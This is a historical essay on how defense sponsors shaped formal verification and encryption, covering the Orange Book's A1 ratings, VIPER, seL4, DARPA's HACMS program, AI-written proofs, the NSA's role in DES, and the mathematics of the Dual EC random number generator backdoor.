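So in 1983 class A2 would have had no entrants, which was a good reason to drop it. But dropping it also affected later work, because a vendor who spent years proving its code would have received the same A1 rating as a competitor who proved only a design. The vendor could not expect the extra work to earn a better rating, or a sale that depended on one.

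### "Travesty of mathematical proof"

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore had written the theorem prover that SRI used in its early security work. In January 1983, seven months before the Orange Book came out, they wrote that researchers were paying a surprising amount of attention to proofs about specifications rather than programs. They added that federal requests for major systems already required contractors to have specifications mechanically checked for security. Government purchasing therefore favored proofs about designs before the Orange Book made that preference official. Boyer and Moore were involved themselves, since one of the checkers ran on their prover and the Office of Naval Research was helping to fund them.

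Two years later they attacked the practice in print. They wrote that a program with a verified design deserved no trust until somebody showed that the running program implemented the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specification and proved things about it. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote them calling this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and saying that the Defense Department had published "official standards authorizing this nonsense".

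For example, suppose a specification covers reading, writing and deleting files, and a proof shows that none of these operations can move secrets to a lower level. Late in the project, the programmers add a command for renaming files. A Trojan horse that can read secret files could now leak a secret by spelling it out in the new name of an unclassified file. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the specified design, which has no rename command.

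Peter Neumann, who had led the PSOS work at SRI, defended design proof in a 1994 interview. He said code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong", so the quickest benefit came from showing that a design was bad. He also considered it unrealistic to prove a system from top to bottom, because systems keep changing and the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time the evaluators had finished with one.

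Neumann's argument is a good reason to spend scarce effort on designs when the aim is to find mistakes, but a weaker reason to put the result on a scale that buyers use to compare products. The book accurately named class A1 "Verified Design", but it called the division containing that class "Verified Protection", which a purchasing officer could easily take as a statement about the machine.

The System Development Corporation (SDC), a defense contractor, had already run into the problem that Boyer and Moore described. In early projects such as Autodin II, it first gave formal specifications to programmers, who treated them like code and could not understand them. It then hired mathematicians to work separately from the programmers. The two groups raced to finish and, as SDC's Clark Weissman put it, "code won". The programmers departed from the design without updating it, and the mathematicians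 derived the specification from the code, so a proof about that specification can't have guided the people who wrote the program.

SDC did better on Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, which it began in 1984. It taught the programmers the formal notation, trained the mathematicians in the programming tools and had them review the design documents and the code. They found problems early this way. The work was still slow. On average, the team wrote and proved each specification about three times before it had the right level of detail.

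### The endorsed tools

An A1 rating required a verification system that the center had endorsed. It endorsed three: Good's Gypsy, SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology, which had come out of the PSOS project, and SDC's Formal Development Methodology. Agencies that cared about computer security had funded the research behind all three, and the purchasing standard now gave the tools a protected market.

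Once the center endorsed a tool, its makers had to convert it to run on Multics, which took considerable effort. According to Lipner, the center had bought a Multics machine so that evaluators, vendors and consultants could share a secure computing environment. Having every tool on that machine would have suited the evaluators, but Multics was a large time-sharing system, and researchers were moving to computers of their own.

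The government also put endorsed tools under export controls, as it did encryption, so some theorem provers legally counted as auxiliary military equipment. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that officials had two concerns about exporting security technology in general: foreigners could examine secure systems in detail, and adversaries who adopted the technology would become harder to spy on. The second concern follows from the NSA's double mission.

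Walker, who had done more than anyone to create the center, was furious about its treatment of the tools. In a 1993 interview he said that the conversions had used up everybody's energy, that the restrictions then limited who could see or use the results, and that the NSA had "basically submerged" the technology without advancing it. He said he had complained to the agency's management.

Walker had a stake in this, since he had founded a security company that submitted products to the center. His claim that the technology did not advance at all is too strong, because SDC's methods improved considerably between Autodin II and Blacker, partly through work on its endorsed tool. The rest of his criticism is consistent with the known rules. Lipner's history doesn't discuss Walker's criticism, but Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, is just as critical of the book's overall effect.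 He concludes that it diverted researchers and vendors into "blind alleys", among them mandatory security (label-based rules that users cannot relax) and formal models of it.

Schaefer comes closest to giving the center's side, and his regrets concern the evaluations. The people who wrote the criteria found that they disagreed about what their own words meant, so the center began issuing formal interpretations, which took weeks to years and nearly always added requirements. Vendors complained that the evaluators, many of them recent graduates, knew less than the developers they were judging. Schaefer also describes having to defend criteria that their writers knew were flawed, because reopening the text might have delayed its adoption as a department-wide standard. He admits that the slow, overcautious process drove vendors away, and that some dropped their products because the hardware had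 become obsolete during the evaluation.

### Three products and a small market

In 1985 SCOMP, which Honeywell had first conceived as a secure front end for Multics, became the first system to reach A1. The verification tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, which was almost the same apart from the formal work. Honeywell therefore decided to do no more formal work and aimed for B3. This is unusually direct evidence of how the standard steered verification.

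Blacker earned its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. It both encrypted communications and separated users by clearance, but SDC verified only the separation, against the Bell–LaPadula model. The team had considered a model that included encryption and concluded that this was beyond the state of the art and more than the rating required. It was building a product and had no reason to pay for research that would not improve the rating.

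DEC's VAX security kernel got further than any other system that never reached the market. DEC conceived it in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. The company protected it from sabotage by keeping the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to its internal network. Outside customers tested the kernel successfully from late 1989. The developers were confident that it would earn an A1 rating, although they never completed the formal specification, which would have been over 12,000 lines long.

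Lipner, the manager responsible, canceled the product in 1990 because he judged that too few customers would buy it. The kernel was a time-sharing system, and most customers had moved to workstations. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the common way to connect machines in a building. The hardware was now slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer models. Export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies.

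These failures reinforced each other. Because the market was small, each copy had to cover a large share of the development cost. Proof and evaluation took years, so the product arrived late and looked outdated next to ordinary computers. Buyers chose cheaper, newer and less secure machines, which kept the market small.

The government often failed to act on the demand it had created on paper. According to a member of the SCOMP project, agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waived or weakened the requirement. Schaefer tells of a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force specify a B2 system on the grounds that only Multics had that rating, so the requirement was anticompetitive. Other offices demanded A1 for systems that needed only B1, and at least one asked for A2, a class that did not exist. Even at the center, the director and most office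 chiefs would not use the products on its list.

The simple ranking that Schell had wanted for purchasing officers also made proof harder. Because each class included everything below it, a small device with one simple function could not earn a high rating through a thorough proof alone. An A1 system needed all the features of a B3 system, which made it larger and harder to verify. SDC's kernel for IBM computers met the A1 requirements for architecture and formal verification. Schaefer thinks it would still have received a D, because it ran a separate operating system for each group of users and could not track what individual users did inside one.

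Critics abroad, especially in Britain, wanted separate ratings for features and for evidence, so that developers could apply formal verification to simple systems. The international Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, largely followed that approach. Schaefer and Walker still preferred the Orange Book's simple ranking because they thought buyers would find the choices confusing.

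By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluations at B2 or above. The center shifted its focus to the lower classes with the slogan "C2 by '92", backed by a 1987 policy that agencies handling national security information should use C2 systems. Lipner's yearly counts, which include new versions of old products, total 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998. Sixty were at C2 or B1, which required no formal proof, and four were at A1.

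MacKenzie and Pottinger found in the mid-1990s that verification of secure systems had never progressed from designs to code, and that even design verification was no more common than ten years earlier. People building safety-critical systems, many of them in Europe, were taking over the lead in applying formal methods.

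## Defense programs and civilian demand in formal methods since 1990

Defense agencies kept paying for proofs after the Orange Book failed in the market, but chip makers, railways and later cloud companies began to want them too. Comparing what each group asked for is one way to find out what a military sponsor adds.

### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

In the 1980s the British Ministry of Defence wanted a microprocessor it could trust with people's lives. Its electronics laboratory at Malvern, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), had found ordinary chips unsuitable. Cullyer's *Hardware integrity* reports that manufacturers described their chips' instructions imprecisely and changed a popular chip's behavior while it was still on sale. Cullyer and colleagues at RSRE designed VIPER, a deliberately simple 32-bit processor that stops whenever it detects an error.

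The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the chip's registers and memory, the second divides an instruction into steps, the third shows how the main components connect, and the fourth lists the individual logic gates. A complete proof would show that the gates do what the top level requires. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, whom RSRE engaged for the upper levels, proved that the second level matches the first but did not finish the proof for the third. RSRE checked the gates by informally translating the design into another language and simulating it with test patterns from a hand-written program.

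The marketing was less careful. RSRE licensed a small company, Charter Technologies, to sell the technology from January 1988, and sales literature promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. That April a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical defense equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988). A month later Cohn sent RSRE a report warning that such claims could have "catastrophic results" if people took them as assurance that the design could not fail. Charter complained that it did not see this warning until mid-1989, according to a press article that Windley (1990) circulated in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*.

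NASA then commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company, with money that came through DARPA. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), Brock and Hunt concluded that there was too little evidence for the claim of proof. They also found gaps in the top-level specification, which would have mattered even if every proof had been complete. VIPER is supposed to halt if its memory fails to respond in time, but the specification does not represent time, so it cannot express this requirement.

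VIPER's specification also treats addition incompletely. A word of thirty-two 1s can stand for 4,294,967,295 or, if the programmer is using signed numbers, for −1. The specification defines which pattern of digits results from adding two others, but it never connects the patterns to signed or unsigned numbers or defines what the overflow signal means. It therefore gives a programmer no basis for proving that a program correctly adds 2 and −3.

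John Kershaw, who led the project, replied in the review's foreword that careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips justified confidence in the design. He conceded that, in strictly mathematical terms, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device. According to the minister's answer in Hansard (1991), nobody had found an error in the design by May 1991, so the dispute was about the claim of proof, not a failure.

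It still did commercial damage. The first customer outside defense, a railway signaling company in Adelaide working on an A$12 million project, threatened legal action in 1990. Marconi, which was making the prototypes, had no commercial orders. Charter sued the ministry for misrepresentation. In his May 1991 answer, the minister declined to say more, citing "current legal proceedings", but added that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used VIPER. Questions in Hansard show that Charter was in the hands of liquidators by June. The case never came to trial.

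MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, argued that the affair revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. To Cohn it meant a complete formal derivation, while RSRE also counted exhaustive simulation and informal steps. In the United States, the Orange Book, whatever its other faults, had defined what an A1 proof covered. The British ministry marketed VIPER as proved before anyone had agreed on how to judge that claim. In April 1991 it tried to be more definite with an interim standard, 00-55, that called for formal methods in safety-critical defense software.

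### A wrong quotient and a $475 million bill

Commercial chip makers took up formal verification after an error in one of their own products. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip computed quotients using a lookup table that was missing a few entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. *Byte* magazine estimated that one random division in nine billion would go wrong, so a tester who tried a million random pairs had roughly one chance in 9,000 of finding the fault. Intel offered replacements and took a $475 million charge.

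That figure put the value of verification in terms a finance director could understand. Hardware companies also had model checking, which suited them better than long proofs. In model checking, a program explores every state a design can reach. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France developed the technique independently in the early 1980s.

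To check a controller that lets two devices share one connection, an engineer writes down the rule that the two devices must never have permission to use it at the same time. The model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state in which both devices have permission, it prints the sequence of steps that led there, which the engineer can use to find the mistake. If it never reaches such a state, the rule holds for the whole model.

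Designs are hard to check because they can have so many states. A design with 100 one-bit storage elements can have 2^100 states, or about 10^30. Around 1990, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began representing sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them, which let them check designs with more than 10^20 states.

Some early model-checking papers acknowledge funding from both DARPA and the National Science Foundation, so the military partly funded a technique that solved a commercial problem. But the acknowledgments show only who funded the work, and Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists and the chip industry would have been interested in checking circuits with or without DARPA.

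### Civilian buyers and their reasons

European railways and aviation needed proof mainly for safety. Engineers wrote the safety software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, by refining a mathematical specification step by step into code. In Britain, researchers at Southampton University developed SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language designed to make proofs easier. Government projects that used it in the 1990s included SHOLIS, which helps naval crews operate helicopters safely at sea. The National Academies call SHOLIS the first serious attempt at proof for a non-trivial system. The automatic prover could take days on a single part of the program.

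By 2011 SPARK was the basis of iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers predict aircraft paths and conflicts. It has 250,000 lines of code and may be the largest system ever formally proven. To prove that memory would never run out, its developers had to set limits in advance, such as the maximum number of aircraft the system would consider. The prover processed more than 150,000 conditions in about three hours. Much of the skill involved came from British defense work, but the largest application was for a civilian air traffic service.

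Engineers at cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft argued that proof would let them change critical software faster. For decades, advocates had argued that formal methods were worth their cost because nothing else gave as much assurance. According to the National Academies, this failed to persuade most companies because nobody could put a value on the extra assurance.

Amazon runs a program more than a billion times a second to decide whether a request may reach a customer's data. Changing this program is risky because a small mistake could lock out customers or let in strangers. In 2024 Amazon replaced it with a version whose developers could prove that each optimization kept the specified behavior. The benefit customers could see was that the new version ran three times as fast.

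Facebook chose much weaker proofs that required almost no extra work from its programmers. Its INFER tool analyzes a typical change to the company's mobile applications in under ten minutes, but it proves only the absence of a few kinds of error. The words "formal methods" could also put people off, so an Amazon engineer who wanted colleagues to try model checking called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", as Fisher and colleagues recount. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* names Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, all of which fund Brookings, as leading adopters. It also acknowledges that full verification was far from being a normal tool for the average developer.

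### Two finished proofs persuade DARPA

DARPA's largest demonstration of formal methods, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), ran from 2011 to 2016. Kathleen Fisher, a programming-language researcher, founded the program and managed it until leaving for Tufts University in 2014, after which others at DARPA, including Raymond Richards, ran it. Fisher and colleagues wrote that two existing pieces of software, neither of them from the American defense establishment, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program because they suggested it might succeed.

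CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), came from the French public research institute INRIA. Its author, Xavier Leroy, proved that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Researchers at the University of Utah later tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in all. The few they found in CompCert were in parts the proof had not covered or in its model of the hardware.

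The other was seL4, which a team at Australia's national computing research center, NICTA, announced in 2009. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that must run with full privileges, and so a descendant of the security kernel. The team wrote an abstract model of what seL4 should do and proved that about 10,000 lines of C code implement it. Later they extended the proof to the machine code. The Orange Book had left out this kind of code proof in 1983 because nobody could do it then.

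Verifying seL4 still took a lot of labor. The team spent 2 person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and 9 improving the tools. At 250 working days a year, verifying 10,000 lines of code in 11 person-years comes to about 3.6 lines a day, within the two to six that specialists managed in the 1980s. The seL4 team proved far more about each line, and anybody can reuse the result, but the labor per line had hardly fallen. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code.

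### The quadcopter and the helicopter

HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. Researchers worked on vehicles in pairs, one open and one restricted. The Air Team's open vehicle was a commercial quadcopter whose code anyone could study, and its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. NICTA supplied the operating systems, the software company Galois built new programming languages, and Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota made tools for proving properties of the whole system. Fisher and colleagues give no budget for the program.

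Before any of this work, DARPA gave a red team of professional penetration testers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They also broke into the Little Bird, which surprised Boeing's engineers, as Fisher recalled in a December 2025 interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

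| Stage | What the Red Team had | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, all code and design documents, wireless attacks only | No way in |
| Phase 2, both vehicles | The same, plus full control of a compartment running ordinary Linux and the camera software | Destroyed the camera software but could not leave the compartment |
| Phase 3, Little Bird in flight with two test pilots | Its own malicious code in the camera compartment | Repeatedly crashed the compartment, which restarted each time; the pilots noticed nothing |

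The second phase relied on seL4 to keep the compartments apart. It also tested a more realistic case than the first, because a weapons maker can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle. Fisher and colleagues compare replacing only part of the software to protecting a house from earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations and leaving most of the house as it was.

Fisher and colleagues had managed or overseen HACMS, so they had an interest in its success. But DARPA later took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and nobody there broke in. Although the Anderson panel's warning about failed attacks still applies, the HACMS attacks supplemented proofs, and the two together are much better evidence than either alone.

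### What the proofs covered

The Air Team proved three main properties of the quadcopter. The software never reads or writes memory it should not, which rules out a large class of common attacks. The vehicle discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. Any valid message that reaches the vehicle eventually has its effect on the motors.

The third property doesn't cover messages that never arrive, so jamming the radio would not violate it. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers could not touch the vehicle, though phase 3 did include malware planted by a disloyal maintenance worker. Using a model of the whole system, they judged that safe flight did not depend on the camera. That was right for a helicopter that needed the camera only for its mission, but on a drone that steers by its camera, an attacker who controls the camera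 compartment could cause a crash without leaving it.

These exclusions came partly from the program managers. They focused on remote attacks because a remote attacker can hit many vehicles at once, and they assumed correct hardware to limit the program's scope. Both decisions were sensible, but they determined what the researchers worked on, and someone studying chips with hidden flaws would have had no place in HACMS.

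The choice of vehicles also shaped the research. Aircraft have to respond in real time, so the teams worked on control software, message formats and small operating systems rather than on software such as databases. The deadlines favored teams that could give the Red Team a working vehicle every 18 months, and those teams had little reason to prove properties that no attacker would test. The open quadcopter let researchers publish their code and methods, which would have been difficult if the program had used only the Little Bird. Secrecy limited this work much less than it had limited the tools endorsed for the Orange Book.

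### From a demonstration to a requirement

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military purchasers would start to demand proofs, and that companies would acquire the skills to win those contracts and then make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers. Stephen Walker had hoped for something similar from trusted computers in 1978. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the success of HACMS led Congress to include a clause in a defense authorization act telling the Pentagon to study the program's methods.

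The National Academies found in 2025 that the Pentagon's security approvals still concentrated on features, such as encryption and audit logs, and on how people operate a system. Assurance isn't a feature, so it has no obvious place in a list of functions that a contractor must deliver. Civilian vendors selling software to the government had to attest to secure development practices, but software that agencies developed themselves was exempt.

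Mills, Kapadia and Price, who all work with DARPA, make a similar complaint in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (2025), describing the successes of formal methods in the armed services as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed". They report a newer test on an MRZR, a light military vehicle, in which attackers who had broken in still could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. The Army was considering applying the approach to a whole line of purchases, and the Air Force and Navy were also taking part.

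Later programs took on problems that HACMS had avoided. One lesson of HACMS was to write code and proof together, because proving things about old code is much harder. But the armed forces own a great deal of old code, and V-SPELLS (Verified Security and Performance Enhancement of Large Legacy Software) develops tools for modernizing it piece by piece. Assured Micropatching, the program behind the MRZR test, repairs software whose source code has been lost. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers, because HACMS had relied heavily on people with doctorates.

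Mills and colleagues list V-SPELLS among the tools the Army can already use, and PROVERS among newer programs whose direction it can still influence. They also cite DARPA's estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. Results from HACMS can't support that estimate for the whole military, because the program tested a few vehicles after experts had largely rebuilt their software.

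### When AI writes the proof

The shortage of experts has been the strongest reason the field depends on rich sponsors, and AI is changing that. Asking an AI model for a proof is unusually safe because a small, reliable program can check every step. If the checker finds a mistake, it rejects the proof and the model tries again. In the *Cognitive Revolution* interview, Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, said that engineers can now ask a model for a program and its proof at the same time. Since then, AI models have become able to write long machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems.

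The seL4 figures suggest how much work this might save. The proof took 11 of the team's 22 person-years, and a similar project would not have to repeat all of the 9 spent on tools. If a model did the proving without human effort, a similar kernel might need little more than the 2 person-years of ordinary design and coding, plus the time to write the specification. The actual saving would be smaller, since people still have to guide the model and maintain the proof. Cook's estimate for a recent Amazon project also suggests a saving. He guessed that the proofs for its new hypervisor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines, are about as long as the code. But that team proved selected properties rather than everything the seL4 team did, and Cook did not attribute the ratio to AI.

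Writing the specification remains hard. If an AI model had completed the VIPER proof in an afternoon, the proof would have shown that the gates produce the specified patterns, but a programmer would still not have known whether those patterns stood for signed numbers. Easier proof therefore weakens a sponsor that steers a field by paying for scarce experts much more than one that steers it by writing the requirements. If the Pentagon someday demands proofs in its contracts, the properties it lists will matter more when any supplier can prove them easily.

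Verification costs were already falling for civilian researchers without much help from AI. The University of Oxford traces its verification of CHERIoT-Ibex, a processor with built-in memory protection, to a third-year undergraduate's project, which others continued with British civilian research money. RSRE had needed a ministry program to verify a simpler chip. Defense money still contributed indirectly to the Oxford work, because the memory-protection scheme, CHERI, came out of DARPA-funded research at SRI and Cambridge University.

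People also carry ideas between sponsors. Fisher later returned from Tufts to DARPA, then ran the cybersecurity initiative at the Rand Corporation. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian agency modeled partly on DARPA, chose Fisher as its next chief executive, starting in February 2026. In the interview Fisher was still using the Little Bird to explain why governments and companies should rebuild critical software with proofs. ARIA was already funding work on mathematical guarantees for AI before the appointment, so it may have picked a leader who shared its interests.

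## How the NSA influenced public encryption standards

Most computer makers could ignore the Orange Book, but encryption standards are harder to avoid because two machines can exchange encrypted messages only if they follow the same rules. Civilian bodies write these standards, but the NSA has considerable influence over them. It advised on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), supplied the random number generator Dual EC, and is now the most prominent customer in a dispute over web encryption.

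### IBM's cipher and the NSA's advice

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) grew out of a 1971 request from Lloyds Bank in London, which asked IBM how to protect the messages sent by its cash machines. IBM had a cipher called Lucifer but no market for it, so it formed a team under Walter Tuchman to develop the idea. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) asked industry for a cipher. According to an internal NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), the first submissions were disappointing, and the NSA started designing a cipher itself. Then a senior NSA official found out about Tuchman's work, and the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with its staff.

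People within the NSA disagreed about whether to help NBS. One camp believed that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading foreign ones, a view the veteran codebreaker Frank Rowlett had held since the Second World War. Once the agency decided to take part, the debate turned to limiting the damage. A single influential cipher might drive out its competitors, leaving the NSA with fewer ciphers to worry about.

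DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and runs 16 rounds. In each round it mixes one half with part of the key, looks the result up in eight tables called S-boxes, rearranges the bits that come out and combines them with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. Every other step is linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key.

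IBM published the tables used in the Data Encryption Standard, called S-boxes, but not the reasons for the numbers in them. Alan Konheim, one of the designers, later recalled that IBM sent its S-boxes to Washington and got back different ones, which passed IBM's tests. Other members of the team insisted that IBM had done the design work itself.

### What a shorter key cost

According to Johnson's history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The NSA redacted the attempt from the copy it released in 2007, leaving only the compromise. A fuller copy released in 2009 includes both.

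Removing eight bits divides the number of keys, and so the time needed to try them all, by 2^8, or 256. In August 1976 NBS held a workshop on machines that could try every DES key. Most participants thought such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and then need between six months and ten years to try all the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by the bureau's successor, it cost about $130,000 and found a key in 4.5 days on average. The table scales the fastest 1976 estimate and the 1998 result to other key lengths.

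| Key length | Number of keys | 1976 machine, all keys | 1998 machine, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (the NSA's request) | 2.8 × 10^14 | 17 hours | 25 minutes |
| 55 bits | 3.6 × 10^16 | 3 months | 2.25 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 6 months | 4.5 days |
| 57 bits | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1 year | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 128 years | 3.2 years |

If a six-month search cost $10 million at 56 bits, a search of the same length would have cost about $2.6 billion at 64 bits and about $39,000 at 48. These figures exclude the cost of designing the machine. A 64-bit key would have been too expensive for even most governments to break, but a small company could have afforded to break a 48-bit key. At 56 bits, a rich intelligence agency could plausibly read DES traffic, but a criminal gang could not.

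Official accounts at the time were less critical of the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the unclassified summary of a secret study, concluded that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. The committee added that IBM had made all the relevant decisions and thought the key more than adequate for commercial use. In a January 1979 speech, Admiral Inman, by then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it.

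All of this can be literally true if "tampering" means secretly altering the mathematics. But a reader of the summary would have thought the NSA had reassured IBM about the key size, when it had argued for a key 256 times easier to search than the one IBM accepted. The summary also says that the NSA assisted only "indirectly" with the S-boxes, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's description of Tuchman working jointly with the agency.

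Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years, and they were right. Nobody publicly cracked a DES message until 1997, when a large network of computers took about five months. But the government kept renewing the standard well past the ten-year mark, and people who had built DES into their equipment were slow to replace it.

### The attack IBM kept quiet about

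The DES key length was public, but suspicion about the S-boxes was harder to settle because a hidden pattern in them could have been a backdoor. Researchers at the Lexar Corporation and Bell Laboratories examined the tables in the mid-1970s. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, neither group found a weakness, but both found features they couldn't explain. The Lexar team thought some structures had undoubtedly been added to strengthen the cipher, while others appeared to weaken it. At an NBS workshop on the mathematics of DES, IBM declined to disclose all its design criteria. It said the NSA had learned sensitive things while testing the algorithm and had asked the company not to discuss them.

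Outsiders eventually rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that follows the difference between two messages through a cipher instead of following either message. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) presented the attack. DES mixes in the key with XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, mixing 1010 and 1100 each with the key 0111 gives 1101 and 1011. Both the original pair and the mixed pair differ in the second and third positions. The same holds for any key, because the key flips the same positions in both strings. So an attacker who knows the difference between two messages also knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box, without knowing the key.

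The S-boxes are supposed to destroy this information, but they do so imperfectly. For any input difference, the 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs. For the difference 110100 in the first S-box, only 8 of the 16 four-bit output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs in 8 of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if all 16 were equally likely.

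The attacker combines such guesses into a likely pattern of differences across the rounds, then gets someone who holds the key to encrypt a huge number of message pairs with the right starting difference. The attacker looks for a pair whose encrypted versions show the predicted final difference. That pair has probably followed the pattern, and only some values of the key bits are consistent with it. With enough such pairs, the attacker can identify the correct bits.

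Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. For every version with up to 15 rounds, their attack was faster than trying all 2^56 keys. Full DES has 16 rounds, so it seemed that its designers had either been lucky or anticipated the attack.

Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead in cryptography.

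One criterion was that, for any nonzero input difference, no output difference may occur in more than 8 of the 32 input pairs, so an attacker's prediction of an S-box's output difference is right at most one time in four. Other criteria make differences spread, so that a pattern has to pass through many S-boxes. The designers aimed for an average of at least 1.6 affected S-boxes a round. Over the 12 rounds that an attacker cannot skip, that makes about 19 predictions, and the chance that all of them are right is at most (1/4)^19, or one in 275 billion. The best attack that Biham and Shamir found on the full cipher needs about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, which would take five years to encrypt at a million a second.

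Coppersmith had an interest in defending the design, but anyone can check the criteria against the published tables, and outsiders had already worked out several of them. NIST's retrospective also accepts that the changes to the S-boxes made DES stronger and that the critics were right about the key.

Even so, the designers missed linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published in 1993. It looks for simple equations that hold either more often or less often than chance. IBM had checked that no single output bit of an S-box came close to satisfying such an equation. Matsui's best equation used all four output bits of the fifth S-box together, a case that IBM's published criterion does not cover. The resulting attack needed fewer messages than Biham and Shamir's, and the attacker did not have to choose them.

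The NSA and IBM strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis but, at the agency's urging, left its key short enough for a wealthy attacker to find by brute force. This probably suited the agency, because any good mathematician might have found a flaw in the S-boxes and exploited it without expensive hardware, whereas the NSA could estimate fairly accurately who could afford to search 2^56 keys.

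The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis hurt cipher designers elsewhere. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published the cipher FEAL. Bert den Boer broke a four-round version the next year using some of the same ideas, and in 1990 Sean Murphy used the method against FEAL before Biham and Shamir's main papers appeared. NTT's designers might have avoided the weakness if they had known about the method, which IBM had known for 13 years when FEAL was published.

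### Dual EC and its second key

Every encryption system needs random numbers, since keys come from them. Someone who can predict a machine's random numbers can work out its keys without attacking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard, SP 800-90, with four methods for stretching a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The NSA contributed one of these methods, Dual EC.

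Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together according to a fixed rule. Adding a point to itself s times, written s·P, is easy even when s is enormous. Working backward from P and s·P to find s is infeasible on a well-chosen curve. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, its state, and repeats two steps, in which x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

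```
new state:   s' = x(s · P)
output:      r  = x(s' · Q), without its first 16 bits
```

On the standard's smallest curve, truncation shortens r from 256 bits to 240. An outsider who sees those 240 bits can't work back to s', so the stream looks unpredictable.

Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = d·Q. The attack then takes four steps.

1. Try all 2^16, or 65,536, ways of filling in the missing bits. About half of them give a point on the curve, and one of these is the true point, R = s'·Q.
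2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the true one, d·R = d·s'·Q = s'·(d·Q) = s'·P.
3. Take the horizontal coordinate. That is x(s'·P), which is exactly how the generator computes its next state.
4. Use each candidate state to predict the next output, and keep the one that matches.

From then on the attacker can compute everything the generator will produce. There are only 65,536 guesses to try, and an ordinary computer can do that many multiplications in seconds or minutes.

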